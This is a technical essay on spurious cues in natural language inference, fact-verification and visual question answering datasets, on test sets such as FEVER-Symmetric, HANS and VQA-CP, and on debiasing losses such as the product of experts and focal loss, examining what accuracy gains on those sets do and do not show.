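# What gains on symmetric and hard test sets show about debiasing methods

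## Spurious cues and the test sets built to expose them

A debiasing method changes how a machine-learning model is trained and aims to make the model rely less on spurious cues. A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine that label in the task itself. A model that has learned such a cue can do very well on held-out data from the same source, where the cue still works, and badly on data where it doesn't. Researchers therefore usually judge debiasing methods on test sets where the cue doesn't help, and report how many points of accuracy the method adds over ordinary training. The meaning of such a gain depends a good deal on how the test set was designed. Much of the literature relies on a few test sets from 2017 to 2019, which cover three tasks.

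### The three tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, the Stanford dataset of 2015. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is labeled entailment, the hypothesis that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family is labeled neutral, and the hypothesis that she is not taking money for them is labeled contradiction. MultiNLI (MNLI) is a later NLI dataset with texts from several genres.

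In fact verification, a claim takes the place of the hypothesis and evidence takes the place of the premise. The standard dataset is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which contains 185,445 claims derived from Wikipedia. Each claim is labeled SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, depending on how the evidence bears on it. For instance, a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai.

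In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a question about it, such as "What color is the dog?", and picks an answer from a large fixed list. If the dog in the image is black, the correct answer is "black", no matter how often similar questions in training had the answer "white".

Each of these tasks requires the model to combine two inputs. A model that does well when given only one of them is predicting the label from cues in that input.

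### Where the cues come from

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. They developed habits, several of which appear in the bamboo example. For an entailment they removed detail about number or gender ("at least three people"), for a neutral sentence they added a purpose, and for a contradiction they added "not". The instructions may have encouraged this. The sample in the guidelines described two running dogs as "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

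To find out how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most frequent label. On the part of MNLI that matches the training genres, it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. No single word accounts for much of this, since even the words most strongly associated with a label are rare. Because there are many weak cues, a test that neutralises only one of them, such as negation, leaves most of the others in place.

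FEVER has the same problem. Annotators produced new claims by altering existing ones, and in trials most of them struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". Thorne and colleagues changed the annotation interface to highlight and discourage such claims, but negation still predicted the label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" were labelled REFUTES, compared with about a fifth of all training claims. The share was even higher for "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to". In the development data, used here as held-out test data, the figure for "did not" was 90%, so the ordinary evaluation rewards a model for relying on the phrase.

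Schuster and colleagues then trained BERT, the pretrained language model used in most of the classic debiasing experiments, on claims without evidence. This claim-only model reached 61.7% on the three-label development set, compared with 33.3% for a majority baseline. NSMN, the leading system of the FEVER competition, which also used the evidence, reached 69.7%.

A claim-only BERT model might be using facts from its pretraining text, which includes Wikipedia. To separate knowledge from phrasing, the same researchers trained an older sentence encoder, InferSent, on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no prior knowledge. Most of its margin over 33.3% therefore seems to come from phrasing. This comparison does not transfer directly to BERT, which scored about four points higher than InferSent, because the difference could come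 from knowledge, better use of the cues, or both.

Knowledge matters much more with current language models. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model tested judged claims above chance from the claim alone, and attributes this to facts stored in the models' parameters. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by at most 0.20. Claim-only tests are still used. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) applies them across several benchmarks, both with classifiers trained on the claims and with language models not trained on the task. The trained classifiers are better for detecting cues in a dataset, because a language model that beats chance without task training may already know the answer.

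The cues also appear when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain much the same cues as the crowd workers', but more consistently. Some newer datasets appear to have fewer cues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, hypothesis-only F1 scores were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing. These scores are limited evidence that the dataset has few cues, because a model that gives nearly every item the same label can also have an F1 score this low.

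### Balanced and anti-biased sets

A test set can remove the benefit of a cue in two ways. In a balanced set, the cue occurs equally often with each label, so a model that follows it does no better than chance. In an anti-biased set, the cue mostly points to the wrong label, so such a model does worse than chance.

The second term comes from *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023). In one experiment, a large RoBERTa model (a successor of BERT) learned to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using only training examples that fit the cues. It got 31.3% of the anti-biased test pairs right, while random guessing would get 50%. Papers often call both kinds of set "unbiased", but the difference matters for debiasing because a model can raise its score on an anti-biased set by predicting the opposite of what the cue suggests, as well as by ignoring the cue.

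### FEVER-Symmetric

The symmetric set for FEVER is the clearest case of a balanced design. For each claim-evidence pair, Schuster and colleagues wrote by hand a second pair that has the same label but states contrary facts. They then swapped the evidence between the two pairs, which reverses the label. In their example, the original claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence connects him with a Los Angeles street gang. The table gives all four combinations, with the sentences shortened.

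| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams stayed in Cuba all his life | He was in a gang with roots in Los Angeles | REFUTES | FEVER |
| Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15 | He was born in Havana and never left the country | REFUTES | written by hand |
| Williams stayed in Cuba all his life | He was born in Havana and never left the country | SUPPORTS | crossed |
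| Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15 | He was in a gang with roots in Los Angeles | SUPPORTS | crossed |

Each claim now occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. The probability of REFUTES given the words in a claim is therefore exactly one half. The researchers did this for 99 SUPPORTS and 140 REFUTES originals, producing 239 groups of four, or 956 pairs. The set has no NOT ENOUGH INFO pairs. Two annotators checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases. The last row of the table is an example of a doubtful label, because membership of a Los Angeles gang suggests that Williams left Cuba but not that he was 15 at the time.

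The construction prevents a model from succeeding with the claim alone or the evidence alone, but a model can still use cues in how the two match. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the written counterpart makes him American in both claim and evidence. A model that only checks whether the nationality word in the claim recurs in the evidence gets all four pairs right. The written evidence also often contradicts real-world facts, so a model that has memorized more facts may do worse than one that has memorized fewer, for reasons unrelated to phrases like "did not".

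The researchers drew the originals at random from the items that NSMN had classified correctly, to see how far performance would drop on the new pairs. NSMN's accuracy on the originals is therefore 100% by design, and a score on all 956 pairs would overstate its performance, so they reported accuracy on the generated pairs, three per original. NSMN fell to 58.7% on these, from 81.8% on the SUPPORTS and REFUTES items of the FEVER development data. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older NLI model, from 80.8% to 55.9%. Neither BERT nor ESIM was used to select the originals, and both lost slightly more than NSMN did, so the selection cannot be the main reason for the drop.

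The generated pairs alone, however, are not balanced. Without the original pairs, each FEVER claim occurs only once, with its label reversed. For example, a claim with "did not" that FEVER labels REFUTES appears only as SUPPORTS. This part of the set therefore leans towards anti-biased examples, and a model that uses only the claim can score below 50% on it. The drop is still good evidence that the models depended heavily on something in the original claims, but it is a less reliable measure of how much they did.

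Schuster, Shah and colleagues later updated the data repository with a version that has new cases, split into 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) applies the same idea without handwritten pairs. It keeps a FEVER claim fixed and swaps the evidence to test whether the model's answer changes to match. Classifiers given the claim reached about 84% accuracy but tended to keep the claim's original answer after the swap. Classifiers given only the evidence were less accurate but more sensitive to the swap.

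### Hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI

Hard subsets are drawn from existing test sets, so they don't require writing new sentences. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on the test set and called the items it labelled correctly "Easy" and the rest "Hard". About a third of the SNLI test set is Hard.

They then tested three strong NLI models of the time, trained normally on the full training data. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% on Easy items and 64.1% on Hard ones. BERT does better, but its accuracy also drops on hard items. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports that a normally trained BERT scored 90.5% on the SNLI test set and 80.5% on its hard subset.

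Since the subset consists of one classifier's mistakes, that classifier scores zero on it. A hard subset is therefore anti-biased with respect to the cues that classifier had learned, but not necessarily with respect to cues it missed. Filtering can also create new cues, in a test set as well as in training data. Gururangan and colleagues describe the problem for training data filtered in the same way. If all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word then mostly indicates that the label is not contradiction.

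The split into Easy and Hard items does not control for difficulty either. Some Easy items contain a cue but are also simple inferences. If the premise has "dog" and the hypothesis has "animal", the word "animal" predicts entailment, but the inference is also sound. Removing such items leaves a set that may be harder even for a model that does not use cues. Mislabelled items probably also collect in the Hard part, since wrong labels are difficult to predict. The 20-point gap for DIIN is therefore at best an upper estimate of what the cues contributed.

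The name "MNLI hard" refers to more than one set of items. The official MNLI test labels are not public, so models could be scored on the original hard subset only through an online system. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore trained a new fastText classifier on the hypotheses and built hard sets from its errors on the development data. A different classifier or different settings would produce somewhat different sets.

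### HANS

For HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, began with a guess about the rules a model might have picked up, and generated sentences on which those rules fail. They targeted three rules, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails when "The actor was paid by the judge" is the premise and "The actor paid the judge" the hypothesis.
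- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. It fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. It fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI encourages models to adopt such rules. In its training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can treat them as a separate case and keep the rule.

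For each rule, the researchers wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half entailed and half not. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any arrangement, so that a model cannot succeed by rejecting odd sentences, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, and a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions both count as non-entailment.

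All four models in the original test, including BERT, labelled almost every entailed pair correctly but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs. BERT did best on lexical overlap but still got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). Crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, with 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs correct, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. The result for BERT has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs it scored 9.5%, with a spread of 9.8 points.

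HANS as a whole is balanced. Every hypothesis consists of words from the premise, so overlap is always high and can't predict the label. The non-entailed half, which many papers report separately, is fully anti-biased, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores zero there. Because HANS is so tightly controlled, its sentences are short and artificial and come from only 30 patterns, which can themselves become cues. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar sentences to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when they withheld entailed passives from the added sentences and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the withheld kind, apparently because it had replaced one crude rule with another.

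### VQA-CP

VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP) changes the training data as well as the test data. An earlier dataset, VQA v2 (2017), balances the data by adding a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. This weakens the link between question and answer, but the remaining link is the same in the training and test data, so models can still gain accuracy by relying on it. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore created VQA-CP by re-dividing the existing data so that the link would differ between the training and test sets.

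To build the VQA-CP datasets, Agrawal et al. pooled the labelled questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. For example, questions that begin with "What color is the" form one group if the answer is "white" and another if it is "black". Each group was assigned as a whole to either training or test. After each group assigned to test, the group that covered the most words still missing from training was assigned to training. Once the test set had about a third of the data, the remaining groups went to training. In the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the words in test questions also occur in training questions. In the version made from VQA v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set.

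VQA-CP v2 is strongly anti-biased. Answering every question with the most common training answer for its opening words gives 32.1% accuracy on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. The 8.8% would be zero if annotators always agreed on the answer. Between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, a model that receives only the question drops from 43.0% to 16.0%, and MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, drops from 59.7% to 36.3%.

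The training and test images are of the same kind, so unfamiliar pictures cannot explain a drop in accuracy. But the re-division does more than remove the benefit of guessing. If "black" never occurs in training as an answer to "What color is the", a model has to learn from other questions that it is a possible answer here. Some models may fail to learn this even though they do look at the image. The split also covers only one kind of cue, the opening words of the question, and it shifts the answers in a regular way. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) notes that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training.

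*Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still used VQA-CP v2 to test debiasing. Nobody can re-divide the pretraining data of today's vision-language models as was done for VQA-CP v2, so researchers test whether the model itself relies on the cue. The basic method, described in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), is to ask the question without the image and see how often the model is still right. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) writes questions whose text strongly suggests one answer and supplies images that make another one correct. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) records each model's answer without the image, keeps the items where that answer is wrong, and counts how often the model repeats it when given the image. These items are also a hard subset, but each model serves as its own bias-only model and so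 gets its own set of items.

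## How debiasing methods work and the gains their authors report

Ordinary training does not favor using evidence over using a cue. For each training example, it computes the loss −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Treating "did not" as a sign of REFUTES lowers the loss on most claims that contain the phrase. The best-known debiasing methods change the loss so that learning the cue reduces it much less, and they leave the architecture and training sentences unchanged.

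Most of these methods use a bias-only model, which receives only the cue or part of the input. Below, b(k) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, and p(k) is the probability given by the main model, the one being debiased.

### Weighting the training examples

Schuster and colleagues proposed a method for FEVER that needs no bias-only model. Each training claim i has a weight 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. The bias of a phrase w towards a label c is the weighted share of claims containing w that have this label:

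bias(w, c) = (total weight of claims with phrase w and label c) / (total weight of claims with phrase w)

Before training starts, an optimiser looks for the α values that minimise

Σ over phrases of [largest bias(w, c) over the labels c] + λ‖α‖

The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the labels. The second keeps the weights from growing too large, and λ sets its strength. The model then trains as usual, except that the loss on claim i is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

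Weighting lowered the share of REFUTES among claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%. With three labels, the share would be about a third if the phrase carried no information about the label. If the REFUTES claims kept a weight of 1, each of the other claims with "did not" would have to count about nine times. A few claims therefore gain a lot of influence, as do any labelling errors among them.

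A bias-only model extends this idea to cues other than phrases. In one of the comparisons by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, each example has the weight 1 − b(y), so an example counts for little if the cue alone gives the right answer. The debiased focal loss of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues adds an exponent:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y)

The exponent γ is called the focusing parameter. At γ = 0 the formula is the ordinary loss, and at γ = 1 it is the weighting that Clark and colleagues used. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 by default.

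The effect of reweighting depends heavily on γ. Suppose the bias-only model gives one label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each when a cue is present, and that these probabilities match the data. Of 100 training examples with the cue, 90 then have the first label. With γ = 1, those 90 examples have a total weight of 9.0 and the other 10 have a total weight of 9.5, so the first label makes up 49% of the weighted data for that cue. With γ = 2, it makes up 9%. This is well below an even one-third share, so a model that fits the weighted data would learn to avoid that label when the cue is present. For a weaker cue, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, γ = 2 gives 31%, which is close to an even share, so the same setting can roughly neutralise a moderate cue and reverse a strong one.

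### Product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities from the two models and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

c(k) = p(k) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · b(j)

Training minimises −log c(y), and this loss updates only the main model. The bias-only model already contributes the cue to the product during training, so learning it in the main model too would lower the loss only slightly. At test time, the main model is used alone. Clark and colleagues train the bias-only model first and freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together, but prevent the bias-only loss from changing any parts that the two models share.

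A classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradient from a single example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the classifier gives that label. With a product of experts, the strength is 1 − c(y), where c(y) is the probability the product gives it. If there are three labels and the main model still gives each a probability of one third, the product equals the bias-only prediction, and the push on the correct label is as follows.

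| b(y), the bias-only probability of the correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the cue gives the answer away) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 (no usable cue) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 (the cue misleads) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training treats the three examples alike. With a product of experts, the example where the cue misleads has 9.5 times as much influence as the one where the cue points to the right answer.

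Of the 100 examples from before, 90 follow the cue. Ordinary training pushes the score of the label that the cue suggests up by 0.67 in each of those 90 and down by 0.33 in each of the other 10, for a net upward push of about 57. With a product of experts, the score is pushed up by 0.10 in each of the 90 and down by 0.90 in each of the 10, so the pushes cancel out. If the bias-only probabilities are accurate, training therefore doesn't push an undecided main model towards learning the cue. With a product of experts, the 10 examples where the cue misleads also supply slightly more than half of the total push on correct labels, compared with a tenth in ordinary training. Hard subsets and the non-entailed half of HANS consist of examples like these 10.

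When the main model gives every label the same probability, the product of experts and the weighting with γ = 1 differ only by a constant factor. They diverge once the main model has learned something. Suppose it gives the correct label 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, while the bias-only model gives 0.90 to a wrong label and 0.05 to each of the others. Ordinary training then pushes toward the correct label with a strength of 0.10, and the weighted loss with slightly less. The product gives the correct label only 0.49, so it pushes with a strength of 0.51. To reduce that push, the main model has to become confident enough to outweigh the bias-only model's wrong prediction.

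Clark and colleagues showed another difference with artificial cues. They added a token to the hypotheses in MNLI that almost always ruled out one of the three labels without indicating which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so all the weights were nearly equal. On test data with random tokens, an ordinarily trained model (an older recurrent one, not BERT) scored 68.1%, the weighted one 70.4% and the product of experts 77.3%. A model trained with random tokens, and so with no cue to learn, scored 78.9%.

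The theoretical case for the product depends on an assumption. Divide the input into the cue and everything else. If the two are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives

P(label | whole input) ∝ P(label | everything else) · P(label | cue) / P(label)

When the labels are equally common, the last factor makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies P(label | cue), so the main model only has to learn P(label | everything else), which is what a debiased model should compute. In real text, however, other parts of the input often indicate whether a cue is reliable in a given case.

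### Learned-Mixin

Clark and colleagues also built a dataset that violates the assumption. A token at the start of each hypothesis matched the label nine times out of ten in 80% of the examples and was random in the rest. A token at the end showed which case applied, but the bias-only model did not see it. When the end token marked the start token as random, the model trained with a product of experts assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that the start token suggested. A model that ignored the start token would assign 33%. During training, the main model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution in these cases, and it kept doing so when used alone.

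Their Learned-Mixin method therefore lets the influence of the bias-only model vary from one input x to another:

c(k) ∝ p(k) · b(k)^g(x)

The main model computes the exponent g(x), which is never negative, from its last hidden layer. The formula is the product of experts when g(x) is 1 and omits the bias-only model when g(x) is 0. On the artificial data, g(x) was close to zero when the cue was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. With this method, accuracy on test data with random cues was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training.

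With this extra freedom, the main model can learn the cue itself and set g(x) close to zero everywhere. To prevent this, the variant Learned-Mixin +H adds a loss penalty proportional to the entropy of b(k)^g(x), rescaled to sum to one. Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal, so the penalty favours values of g(x) that keep the bias-only contribution strong.

On VQA-CP v2, ordinary training reached 39.2%, the product of experts 39.9%, Learned-Mixin 48.7% and the +H variant 52.1%. Clark and colleagues report that they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set because they had no suitable development data, so the last figure needs some caution.

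### Confidence regularisation

The methods so far weaken the training signal from examples that fit the cue, and such examples can make up much of a dataset. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to keep this signal and lower only the confidence that the model learns from it. They first train a teacher, an ordinary model with the same architecture as the main one, and record its probabilities t(k) for each training example. They then flatten these probabilities according to how well the bias-only model does:

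s(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − b(y))

The main model trains to match s instead of the original labels. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. If b(y) is 0.90, the target becomes 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If b(y) is 0.05, the target stays close to the teacher's probabilities, at 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. The correct label remains the most probable in both cases.

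For an undecided main model, the push on the correct label is 0.07 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, close to what weighting with γ = 1 gives. But later, a weighted loss keeps pushing the model towards full confidence, only more slowly, whereas the flattened target pushes the probability back down if it rises above 0.40.

Utama and colleagues found that the resulting model was also better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its expected calibration error on matched MNLI was 5.4, compared with 9.0 for ordinary training and 7.7 for the product of experts.

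### Doing without a named cue

All these methods require somebody to identify the cue first. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead used a product of experts that pairs the main model with a small model given ordinary training on the full input. The small model, TinyBERT, reached 67% on MNLI. It has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, BERT-base.

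The method assumes that a small model learns mostly cues. To check this, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. In 43% of them, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the two sentences shared many words. Earlier researchers had found both cues by hand. Because Sanh and colleagues sampled only confident errors, they did not measure how much real inference the model does on the examples it gets right. A model with 67% accuracy on three labels has probably also learned some of the task, and the product of experts discourages the main model from learning that part too.

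This problem became visible when Sanh and colleagues used a larger weak learner, with 41 million parameters. The main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, below chance, and the model labelled nearly every HANS pair as non-entailment.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, obtained the weak model by limiting its training data instead of its size. They trained a copy of the main model for several epochs on a small random sample. In a test with an artificial cue, a BERT model that had seen 2,000 examples scored 98% where the cue was right and 8% where it was wrong. Training on so few examples seems to produce a model that relies mostly on easy cues, at least when the cue is a single token.

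### Gains on HANS and their cost on MNLI

HANS allows the closest comparison, since five of these papers report HANS results for BERT-base trained on MNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported averages over four runs (± standard deviation) of 61.88 ± 1.9 for ordinary training, 66.31 ± 0.6 for the product of experts and 69.26 ± 0.2 for the debiased focal loss. The table compares these averages with those from three of the other papers. MNLI accuracy is for the matched development set unless marked otherwise.

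| Source and number of runs | Method | HANS, ordinary → debiased | Gain | MNLI, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 8 runs | Weighting by 1 − b(y) | 62.40 → 69.19 | +6.8 | 84.24 → 83.54 |
| | Product of experts | 62.40 → 67.92 | +5.5 | 84.24 → 82.97 |
| | Learned-Mixin | 62.40 → 64.00 | +1.6 | 84.24 → 84.29 |
| | Learned-Mixin +H | 62.40 → 66.15 | +3.8 | 84.24 → 83.97 |
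| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 4 runs | Product of experts | 61.88 → 66.31 | +4.4 | 84.51 → 84.19 |
| | Focal loss, γ = 2 | 61.88 → 69.26 | +7.4 | 84.51 → 83.95 |
| | Focal loss, γ = 3 | 61.88 → 71.95 | +10.1 | 84.51 → 82.76 |
| Utama and colleagues, 5 runs | Product of experts | 61.1 → 69.2 | +8.1 | 1.6 points lower (test set) |
| | Confidence regularisation | 61.1 → 69.1 | +8.0 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
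| Sanh and colleagues, 6 runs | Product of experts, weak learner | 62.4 → 68.8 | +6.3 | 84.52 → 81.35 |
| | The same, plus ordinary loss | 62.4 → 67.9 | +5.5 | 84.52 → 83.32 |

Sanh and colleagues give HANS results separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, and the table shows the mean of the two halves. Most gains are between 4 and 8 points. The highest debiased score is 72%, compared with roughly 76% for crowd workers and 50% for guessing.

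In the first three papers, the researchers knew which rules HANS tests when they built their bias-only models. Clark and colleagues used features such as whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added a feature for the parse tree, which covers the remaining HANS rule. None of the researchers trained their models on HANS sentences, but they chose features to fit the test.

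Such knowledge can make the gain much larger. On Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test in which each passage includes a misleading extra sentence, Clark and colleagues tried two bias-only models based on shared words. One was general, and the other was tailored to the test by leaving out pronouns and numbers, which the misleading sentences never share with the question. Learned-Mixin +H raised the F1 score on one version of the test from 42.5 to 48.3 with the general model and to 51.8 with the tailored one.

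Nearly every gain in the table comes with a drop on MNLI. In the focal loss, γ controls this tradeoff. Raising it from 2 to 3 added 2.7 points on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 1.2, although Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose 3 based on its HANS score. The tradeoff can be much worse for weaker base models. With InferSent, an older sentence encoder, the focal loss added 4.1 points on the SNLI hard subset but lowered the score on the full test set by 10.7.

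Sanh and colleagues make a similar trade-off adjustable by adding the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight. A weight of 0.3 recovers 2 points on MNLI and loses slightly less than 1 on HANS. In their work on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the bias-only probabilities during training, so the loss moves towards the ordinary one. With product of experts, this raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%.

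Clark and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the loss on MNLI. One is that cues improve accuracy on data where they hold, so a model that stops using them must lose that accuracy. The other is that the main model has fewer useful examples to learn from, because the method discounts the ones that the bias-only model gets right.

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues traced most of the MNLI accuracy lost with the product of experts to the examples that it down-weights. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the ordinary level, but so did the poor result on HANS. This result fits either explanation. Confidence regularisation had practically the same HANS gain as the product of experts and no loss on MNLI, so on this dataset the gain does not seem to require the loss. Part of the gain may also have little to do with the cue, since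 HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4% when they trained on the teacher's probabilities without flattening them.

The trade-off also appeared on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Its challenge set, PAWS, consists of pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates from 9.8% to 19.8% but lowered accuracy on QQP duplicates from 88.4% to 85.0%. The product of experts reached 49.9% on PAWS non-duplicates, but its accuracy on QQP duplicates fell to 80.8%.

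Utama and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the cue. Their bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the QQP training examples, compared with 12% of the MNLI examples. As a result, many of the flattened targets were close to uniform, and the model learned little from them. Confidence regularisation seems to avoid the trade-off only when enough training examples lack a strong cue.

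### What the authors inferred

Schuster and colleagues concluded that their weighting gives a more robust model, and noted that their symmetric set requires checking the claim against the evidence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also described their gains as improved robustness. They found that the debiased models' losses on individual examples correlated less with the bias-only model's losses than an ordinary model's did, and took this as confirmation that their methods reduce bias. Sanh and colleagues made the same comparison and drew a similar conclusion. The lower correlation shows that the debiased models succeed and fail on different examples than an ordinary model. But a training loss that puts most of its weight on the bias-only model's mistakes should have this effect whether the main model ignores the cue or works against it.

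Some researchers were more cautious. Clark and colleagues wrote that their method mostly reduces the model's need to solve the easy examples, whereas an ideal method would make the model solve them by other means. Utama and colleagues asked whether earlier methods improve language understanding or only bias models in other directions. They argued for confidence regularisation partly on the grounds that it keeps in-distribution accuracy stable, which they regarded as a sign of real improvement.

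More recent methods find spurious cues in new ways, but researchers still judge them by accuracy on shifted data. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks training examples by how early a model learns them, on the assumption that examples with more spurious cues are easier to learn. The method removes each example from training once the model has learned it, which forces the model to use other features. In a set of cow and camel pictures, for instance, the model might first learn the background, then the lighting and finally the animals. A second stage uses the ranks to choose which examples the model should represent as similar and which as different.

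Kappiyath and colleagues report average improvements of 10% on the image datasets UrbanCars and CelebA, and 6% on a third, BAR, when the mix of cues and labels shifts. They also test on MultiNLI.

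## What accuracy on a symmetric or hard set can and cannot identify

Researchers who report a gain on a symmetric or hard set usually take it as evidence that the debiased model relies less on the cue. The inference has four premises:

1. On the test set, the cue does not predict the label, or it mostly predicts the wrong one.
2. A model that answers from the cue alone therefore scores no better than chance.
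3. The debiased model scores higher on this set than the baseline does.
4. Only less reliance on the cue could have raised the score.

The design of the test set largely guarantees the first two premises, and the third is a measurement. A model that only follows the cue cannot score well on such a set, so a high score shows that the model uses something else. The conclusion about debiasing also needs the fourth premise, which accuracy on the set cannot establish. A model can also score higher because it handles the evidence better, has learned to avoid the answer that the cue suggests, or has become more reluctant to give one of the labels.

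### Fewer cue-based answers or better ones

Suppose a model answers a share r of the items in a balanced two-label set from the claim alone. Half of these answers are right, because each claim occurs once with each label. If the model gets a fraction a of the remaining items right, then

accuracy = r/2 + (1 − r) · a

Two invented cases show why a gain is ambiguous. In the first, *a* stays at 0.9 and *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In the second, *r* stays at 0.5 and *a* rises from 0.66 to 0.82. Accuracy rises from 58% to 66% in both cases, but only the first model relies less on the claim. Gains of about this size occur in practice. On FEVER-Symmetric, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 56.5% for ordinary BERT, 64.0% with the debiased focal loss and 66.3% with the product of experts.

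Debiasing could plausibly make a model use the cue less and also compare claim and evidence more carefully. The product of experts emphasises training examples where the cue misleads, and these examples may teach the model to do either or both.

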